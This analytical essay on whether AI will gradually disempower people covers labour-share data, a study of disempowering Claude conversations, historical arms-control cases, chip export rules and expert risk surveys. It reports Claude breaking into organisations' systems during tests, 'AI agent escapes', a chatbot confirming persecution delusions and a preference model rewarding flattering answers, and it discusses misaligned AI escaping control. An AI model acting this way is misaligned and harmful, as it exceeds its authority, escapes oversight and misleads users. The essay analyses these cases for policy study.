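The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend chosen for comparison. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, estimated a gap of about 3 million for a somewhat different group of industries. He assumed their jobs would have kept growing at 1.9% a year, as they did from 2015 to 2019, a period without a recession. The November report uses a longer period that includes the financial crisis, so its trend is lower. Neither trend would necessarily have continued without AI.

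AI may not be the main cause either. The report itself mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and Axios (2026) described two papers that blame remote work for young people's trouble finding office jobs. The wider job market was still fairly healthy in June, and the most threatened jobs are a small share of the total, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026).

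The combination of growing output and falling employment is more relevant to the thesis. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported that the main white-collar industries produce more than 40% of American GDP with 20% of the workers. Their employment has fallen 1.9% since November 2022, while their output has kept growing. We would expect this if institutions needed people less, but it also happens with ordinary progress. American farms employed about 40% of workers in 1900 and employ under 2% now, yet they produce far more food, and the people who left found other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect this time to differ because AI could learn the new jobs as well. We can't test that with the figures since 2022, because they cover only people leaving the old jobs.

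Two studies of occupations give mixed evidence that AI is reducing the need for workers. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a RAND dissertation, found that employment grew faster from 2005 to 2023 in occupations more exposed to AI, though most of that period came before capable chatbots. It also describes hospitals where AI now does the simple tasks on which new medical coders used to learn, which fits the idea that automation makes it harder to train replacements. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's models. It found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 where use was heaviest, but no detectable change in employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, put the lost income at $28 billion a year or more, about 0.2% of what American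 employees earn. That is too little to change how the country's income divides between workers and owners.

That division is the most direct measure of how much an economy needs workers. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of American GDP had stayed near 60% for over a century. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts only businesses outside farming, put the share at 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The two figures cover different parts of the economy, so the gap between them exaggerates the fall. In the bureau's figures, the share was usually above 60% in the second half of the twentieth century. It has fallen by roughly ten points since 2000, mostly before the early 2010s, when AI could do very little office work.

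The record low is therefore weak evidence about AI, but it is also evidence against treating labour's 60% share as fixed. At its rate of decline since 2000, the share would take well over a century to approach zero. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues depends on a much faster decline.

None of these figures measures influence over institutions. Labour's share of income fell by a tenth of output over 25 years, yet American voters replaced the party in the White House five times in that period. A more direct test would compare what citizens want with what governments do. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried this in 2014 with 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. After accounting for the wishes of the rich and of organised interests, they found that average citizens had almost no influence of their own. Critics replied that average and rich Americans agree on most questions, which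 makes their influence hard to separate. If researchers repeated the study every few years, they could see whether governments become less responsive as labour's share falls. Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

### What people hand over in conversation

The evidence about individuals is better. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They defined people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so people who can no longer steer by the stars aren't disempowered if satellite navigation still gets them where they want to go.

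Researchers can rarely see a person's values in a transcript, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. Two people rating at random on a four-level scale would be that close about 62% of the time, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

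| What the study counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

Severe cases were rare, but if people held 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, the rate in the first row would mean about 76,000 severe cases a day. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed elaborate beliefs about surveillance and persecution. In others, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it, with phrases such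 as "it wasn't me".

These rates probably understate the problem, since a user who regrets something may never come back to say so. Most users who showed signs of adopting false beliefs went on believing them.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in a separate set of conversations, on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around that time, but the researchers don't know whether the models caused the increase. Different people may have begun leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

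Two of the study's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic, whose product the study evaluated. The four connect the study to the larger thesis by arguing that teams of people and AI systems may outcompete people working alone before AI can do a job by itself. If the people in those teams often sign off on judgments that aren't really theirs, important work will drift from what people value even though people still do it.

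This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study doesn't test it. A person can hold accurate beliefs and act on their own values while having no say in how their country is run. A minister who takes poor advice from a chatbot still has the full power of the office. The study covers consumer conversations, so it also can't show how officials or managers use AI in their work. Low or rising rates in the study therefore can't establish whether people are losing control of institutions.

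### What happens when people resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the thesis leaves out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He argues that in its scenarios, all feedback reinforces the original change. But people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing riots of the 1830s. Jedlička expects blocs of "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on AI, to clash with radicals who oppose it.

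He calls the possible result a social singularity, a break in social life caused by people's expectation of a technological singularity. It happens when responses to the expected technology become strong enough to redirect the technology. Announcing that the technological singularity has arrived could then help prevent it, if enough people believe the announcement and object.

The charge that Kulveit and colleagues consider only reinforcing feedback is too strong. They discuss at length whether governments, markets and culture could check one another, and argue that using one to check another tends to move the weakness elsewhere, as with Alaska's payments. They also ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both public opinion and the government that people hoped to use against them. But Jedlička is right that open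 conflict hardly appears in their paper. They give protest a few sentences, mostly to argue that a government with advanced AI could suppress it.

The historical cases support both sides. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a hanging offence. The Swing rioters did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots. Jedlička also cites the Hollywood writers, who went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The writers won because studios needed scripts, and the rioters won because farmers needed labourers. If resistance works mainly while employers still need the people who resist, there is strong reason to expect trouble early in the process but little reason to expect resistance to help later.

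The two accounts may therefore disagree mostly about timing. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene. Jedlička accepts that their scenario could play out for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades.

He also objects that they expect disempowerment to be global, even though countries differ. The European Union has strong protections for workers and might cope better than the United States, and China's ruling party controls both its companies and public debate. This objection challenges the last step of the argument, from several failing institutions to a permanent loss everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated it, and replied that countries which give up some of AI's benefits to protect their people may fall behind. The strongest economies could then be those where people have the least influence.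 Their reply depends on Dafoe's theory of competition, and competitive pressure took two centuries to reach Japan. Differences between countries could delay the loss for a long time in some of them, especially if nobody uses AI's advantages to threaten the rest.

### Whether AI could speak for people

A more optimistic objection is that well-aligned AI would solve the problem. If AI systems do what people want, they could warn users who were losing influence and act for them in markets, courts and elections that move too fast for people to follow. This would undercut the claim that people lose influence when they stop doing the work, since AI systems would be doing it on their behalf.

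Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They list AI delegates, systems that would argue faithfully for a person's interests, among the remedies worth developing. But they don't think it's enough to align each system with its own user. A company's AI system would correctly advise the company to replace its staff, and a warning wouldn't change that calculation. The employees' systems could argue that everyone would be better off if companies held back together, but somebody would still have to make the companies agree. As in the race between AI developers, people can understand the problem and still be unable to solve it. Delegates might make agreement easier, because they could negotiate on behalf of millions of people at once. But they would have to be about as capable as the companies' systems, and people with little money might not be able to afford delegates that good.

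AI companies may not sell systems that warn their users. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training so that the AI learns to give answers people like. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. A company that trains on users' immediate approval could therefore produce an AI that tells people what they want to hear.

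*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) goes further and argues that people would lose their autonomy even to AI that always acted in their best interests. Krook compares this to conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to decide for someone who can't make sound decisions. Once an AI system decides better than people do, anyone who overrules it gets worse results, so people gradually stop deciding for themselves and then lose the ability. Krook thinks no benefit could make up for this.

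The comparison works only if people can't take back the power to decide. A patient who always follows a good doctor's advice hasn't lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because the patient can stop, whereas a guardian's ward would have to go back to court. Krook argues more convincingly that people who haven't made a hard decision for twenty years may still have the right to overrule the machine but lack the judgment to know when they should.

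## Attempts to steer AI and what they changed

A single clear exception would refute the general claim, made by some people who fear AI and some who sell it, that nobody can steer a technology that rivals want. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas argues for counting even remote and premodern cases as evidence about technology, because strict rules about which societies count can end up excluding every counterexample. That is a good standard for deciding what is possible, but a prediction about AI also needs cases that resemble it in how many people can make the technology, how easily others can catch them, what they could use instead, and how much they would gain by cheating.

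### Four attempts to hold a technology back

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that by the 1970s the United States might face 15, 20 or 25 countries with nuclear weapons. Today nine countries have them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to get them and to let inspectors check their nuclear plants. Inspection is practical because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants and equipment that few companies sell. The United States also protected allies so that they didn't need their own bombs, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret weapons programmes. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The treaty did not stop India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, or North Korea, which left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

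For a time, the two largest nuclear powers limited their own arsenals as well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. In November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, without a timetable, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*.

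The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the agreement to phase out CFCs, went further than the nuclear treaty because it eventually bound every country, including the largest producers. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members with their costs. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the replacements. Air measurements can also reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, and a year later measurements from South Korea and Japan showed that about half the rise came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell back. The protocol has had much less effect on the CFCs already inside old refrigerators and insulating foam, which are still leaking into the air.

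In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Edits made to an embryo can pass to later generations. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Dozens of other countries already had bans. A third child was born from the same experiment, and nobody has publicly reported another such birth since. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than a measurement of the air, because an edited baby looks like any other, and the public learned of the twins from a journalist and from He's own publicity.

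Clinics probably refrain from editing embryos more because they have little to gain than because they fear being caught. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually screen their embryos instead, so clinics have little reason to risk prosecution. That could change if editing becomes safe and parents want it for more than preventing disease. In 2025, American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing.

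The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed to restrain the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most. It bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides for no inspectors. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built a far larger programme, partly inside institutes that also did ordinary medical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders argued about the cause until Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's role in 1992.

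### How AI compares

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Edited embryos | Germ weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, for now |
| Violations easy to see | Mostly | Yes | No | No | Data centres, but not what they train |
| Substitutes available | Partly: protection by an ally | Yes | Usually: embryo screening | Partly: other weapons | Few |
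| Little to gain by cheating | No | Mostly | Yes | Soviet leaders thought not | No |
| Did restraint hold? | Mostly | Yes | As far as anyone knows | Not in the Soviet Union | |

Restraint on nuclear weapons has mostly held because other countries would probably catch a cheater, even though cheating could bring large gains. Restraint on embryo editing seems to have held because cheating, though hard to detect, brings little gain. The Soviet Union broke the ban on germ weapons when it expected a large gain and a small chance of exposure. Four cases picked for contrast can't prove a rule, but the pattern fits the race models, in which developers hold back if they can trust their rivals or would gain little by racing.

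A developer that ignored a limit on AI could gain a great deal, so the limit would hold only if others could detect violations. Monitoring hardware is fairly promising because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and satellites can spot large data centres. Software is much harder to check. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat, but no comparable method reveals in advance what harm a model might do. An inspector could count the chips in a building and still be unable to prove what they were training. If a developer publishes its model's weights, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3 in July, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and nobody can recall it.

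Some strategists would rely on threats instead of inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance. But a state would have to detect the bid in time, so the threat depends on much the same information as a treaty would. A wrong guess could also start a conflict.

Fujimoto and Benz also repeat three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison found between AI and nuclear weapons. Companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is digital, and its advances come from small laboratories and computing clusters. It also improves faster than diplomats can negotiate. The point about small laboratories is out of date for frontier models, which need enormous data centres, but the speed of improvement is a serious problem. At the latest doubling time, METR's time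 horizon would grow 64-fold during a two-year negotiation.

### Slowing a rival

People who want to change the pace of AI can try to slow a rival, themselves or everyone. Only slowing everyone would answer the claim that no one controls the process as a whole, because if one company or country slows down, the others can carry on. The strongest measure of 2026 aimed to slow a rival.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies have partly got round this by smuggling chips and by renting them in other countries. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* put the smuggling at about $1 billion of chips in a few months of 2025. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop the renting. It requires suppliers and data-centre operators anywhere in the world to have a licence to use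 advanced chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres are counted together towards the limit and that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad.

The licensing threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A Chinese company can still rent that many in one place without a licence, about a twentieth of the roughly 16,000 that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. It might rent more by spreading its work over several unconnected sites, but that would help it serve customers more than train a large model, because the chips in a big training run have to exchange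 data constantly.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents most of its computing power abroad. One unnamed person with knowledge of its operations said that in the worst case, if Moonshot loses all that access, it expects the usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more, which would delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until around the middle of 2027. The department will decide on licences case by case, and operators who already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe, where the same rule applies, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors.

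American companies can slow Chinese ones without the government's help. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November release date for a new flagship model partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. But Moonshot has reportedly responded by distilling from Google's and Meta's models, so one company's defences may do little unless its competitors have them too.

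The earlier chip controls seem to have limited how many customers Chinese companies could serve more than how good their models became. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the top American models on some tests in July, but within days the company had too few chips to take new subscribers. In The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026), the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk estimates that the American lead had shrunk from months to weeks. Two months later Trump put it at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to say with much confidence how much the controls have lengthened the lead.

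The new rule affects training more directly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap to widen in the near term. The rule may not survive, though. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and that it had backed a bill to extend its powers. A court might conclude that the department still needs that bill to become law.

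Even if the rule works, slowing China makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, more enmity can cancel out a longer lead. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and the enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level (the lead divided by the enmity) would stay at 0.4. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). American officials don't seem to plan to use the extra time for safety. Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

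### Rules for companies

Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the European Union, and fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to any developer that sells models there, so it covers American companies that their own government has declined to regulate.

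The first big test of these powers is the summer's hacking incidents. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests because a testing partner had left it connected to the real internet. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Officially, the Commission has only asked them for information. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that their replies arrived on 24 November, and that the Commission wants to know how they have changed their risk assessments since the incidents.

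Some lawyers think the companies are safe because the Act exempts research on models that are not yet on sale. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read the exemption more narrowly, saying that the law does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. If so, the Commission can punish a company after an escape, but it can do little about a model that stays inside the company, even one that does a large share of the company's research. These powers therefore barely affect the feedback loop.

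In the United States, AI companies have only made promises. On 29 September, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have independent directors oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted.

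The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January. The commitment on directors is softer. They "will aim" to meet by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also sets no common auditor or testing method.

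The industry has made a similar promise before. In July 2023 seven companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, which are not among the six, agreed with the Biden administration to some outside oversight of their systems. O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing. The new dates are an improvement because it will be clear on 1 January whether each company has an auditor. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same problem, so American law prescribes what they must check and, since the Enron scandal, a regulator has inspected their work. AI auditors do not yet have an equivalent law or regulator.

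A company could keep every promise in the accord and still develop models faster than before. The clearest cases of companies slowing their own work are OpenAI's two-week training pause and Anthropic's six-week delay, and neither required other companies to stop.

### What governments have agreed with each other

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a written statement and the official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The agreement that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen two years later is broader but less definite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted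 that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him applying the requirement first to "any military decisions" and then only to a "major military operation". Global Times reported Xi saying, more generally, that AI must always remain under human control.

Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be hard because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is still "involved", and satellites can't distinguish that officer from one who thought about it for an hour. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice.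 They would then have handed over the decision while appearing to keep the agreement.

The two countries also agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The first step matters because OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks such modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, but he sees some value in the talks as a way to build confidence.

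Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing them, include many more countries. In November, after more than a decade of discussion, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and gave experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Most members wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia did not, and some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The head of the UN had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN vote a month earlier.

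The convention works by consensus, so a few members can hold up the rest. Campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blame this for years of stalemate. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines faced the same obstacle in the 1990s, so they wrote a separate treaty in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, and the open trade in mines almost stopped, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave so they could use mines to defend themselves. A treaty without the strongest powers can change what most countries do, but members who feel threatened by a country outside it are the most likely to leave.

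### Direction and pace

The attempts to steer AI in 2026 look more successful if they are judged by the direction of the technology instead of its pace:

| Attempt | Whom it slows | Effect on direction | Effect on pace by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip rule | A rival | Pushes Chinese developers towards Chinese chips | Expected delays of months for some developers |
| EU AI Act | Nobody on purpose | Makes developers assess risks and report incidents | None visible |
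| White House accord | Nobody | Adds monitoring and outside checks, if companies keep their word | None |
| US–China statements | Nobody | States a limit on military use | None |
| UN weapons talks | Nobody | Undecided | None |
| Delays by OpenAI and Anthropic | Themselves | More work on security and safety | A few weeks for some models |

Older attempts to control technology also mostly changed its direction. Governments banned gene-edited babies while gene editing overall advanced quickly, and in 2023 Britain approved the first medicine made with the editing tool CRISPR, for two inherited blood diseases. Nuclear power spread to countries that gave up the bomb, and people kept their refrigerators after CFCs were phased out. In each case governments could forbid one product or use and leave the rest of the field alone. That is harder with a frontier model, because the ability to find security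 holes in software helps people both repair them and break in. Limits on uses leave a dangerous general ability in place, and a limit on the ability itself would also hold back much of what people want from AI.

In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Laboratories apparently complied until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. So people have deliberately slowed a promising technology worldwide without a law. But the pause lasted seven months, the field was small, and nobody yet had a product to sell.

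Slowing all frontier AI would take a stronger measure, and the most obvious is limiting the supply of chips. The November rule has already made suppliers responsible for finding out who ultimately controls a foreign data centre's customers, and anyone enforcing a worldwide limit would need similar records. An earlier American rule, from January 2025, went further. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners and limits on how much many others could buy. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and has now withdrawn it. Both rules show that one government can strongly influence the world's computing supply, but neither limited what American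 companies could train at home, which a worldwide slowdown would have to do.

Restricting a rival's chip supply also gives the rival a reason to stop depending on that supply. Chan expects the restrictions to make Chinese AI less vulnerable to outside pressure over time, as developers move to Huawei's processors. If that happens, the United States will no longer be able to impose a worldwide limit through chips alone and will need China's agreement. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of the leading Western developers.

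## Whether competitive pressure is a catastrophic risk

Most attempts to steer AI in 2026 barely affected its pace, partly because every company and government involved feared falling behind. If this competitive pressure is dangerous in itself, perhaps regulators should measure and try to reduce it, as they do with infectious diseases. They would first need to know what kind of danger it is.

In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) point out in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, as later investigations showed, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than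 its competitors, and a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

Competition might be a risk in its own right, able to cause a catastrophe even if nothing else goes wrong. It might instead be a risk factor, which makes other dangers more likely, as smoking does with heart disease. Or it might be too general to be either, just as gravity contributes to every plane crash but doesn't explain why a particular plane crashed. In Uber's case it was a risk factor, because it was one reason emergency braking was off in the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian.

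### Adding structure to accident and misuse

Before 2019, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system does something unintended, and misuse, in which people use a system to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than who set it off. They proposed a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and surroundings that led people to the last step.

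AI can also change the situation in which people make decisions. If AI made missiles and submarines easier to track, a government might fear losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack and strike first in a crisis. A nuclear war could start this way without any AI system failing or anyone misusing one.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many such situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. The Cuban Missile Crisis is a hard case for this argument. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a Soviet submarine whose captain and political officer had agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo during the crisis. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be aboard, persuaded the captain to wait. One person apparently made an enormous difference, but the problem was still structural, because two governments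 had created a situation in which peace depended on which submarine he had boarded.

Hendrycks and colleagues list an AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, along with malicious use, accidents in organisations, and AI systems that escape control. They treat it separately because it needs its own remedies, such as safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. Imprisoning terrorists or improving a laboratory's safety culture would not stop a race. This is a good reason to give competition its own chapter in a policy document, but a weaker reason to call it a risk in its own right, because on their account a race does its damage by pushing people to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them.

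Critch (2021) makes a stronger claim in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A RAAP is a process that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may even be easier than persuading one member to stay behind.

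Critch's main story is about a "production web". Companies adopt AI systems that manage staff, and companies without them fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and go on supplying people with cheap goods. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Critch then varies the details, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to avoid losing customers to digital currencies, but the ending stays the same. He describes competition as a control loop that keeps production on course by eliminating whatever is slower, though he warns against treating the process as an agent with wishes.

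Critch tells three versions of his story with the same ending, but he chose which details to change, so they don't prove that the process is robust. His companies also pursue goals that nobody fully understands, left over from their early training. If their AI systems reliably served the shareholders, it isn't clear when they would start using up the farmland and water that shareholders need to live. So his story depends on misaligned AI as well as competition, and competition again makes another danger worse.

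Gradual disempowerment comes closer to a catastrophe caused by competition alone. It requires no accident or misuse, only that institutions replace people because their rivals do. Governments would still have to fail to tax, regulate or redistribute, but the harm does not depend on any single failure.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks, including competition. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

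For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once on the assumption that current practice would continue, and again on the assumption that organisations and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five came out as the most severe under current practice:

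| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, current practice | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Only 68 experts rated competitive dynamics, and the 95% confidence interval for its 16.6% figure runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, so the item's exact place in the ranking means little. The definition they used matters more, because it already included a second danger, the release of unsafe systems. It described developers or states racing for advantage and thereby "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems".

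The experts' comments show that a single disaster could count under several headings. One expert raised their ratings after deciding that very severe scenarios "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics". Another counted the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot as a harm of competition, reasoning that competition pushes companies to build systems that keep users talking. The chance of at least one disaster from the first three rows of the table could be as high as 59% if the rows describe entirely separate disasters, or as low as 21.5% if they describe the same ones. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate the combined chance, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

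The estimated chance of catastrophe from competition fell by more than half in the scenario with pragmatic efforts, a larger proportional drop than for dangerous capabilities, weapons or power centralisation. Experts may think competition is easier to fix. But the scenario assumes that companies and governments are already making the efforts that competition is supposed to prevent, so this assumption accounts for part of the drop.

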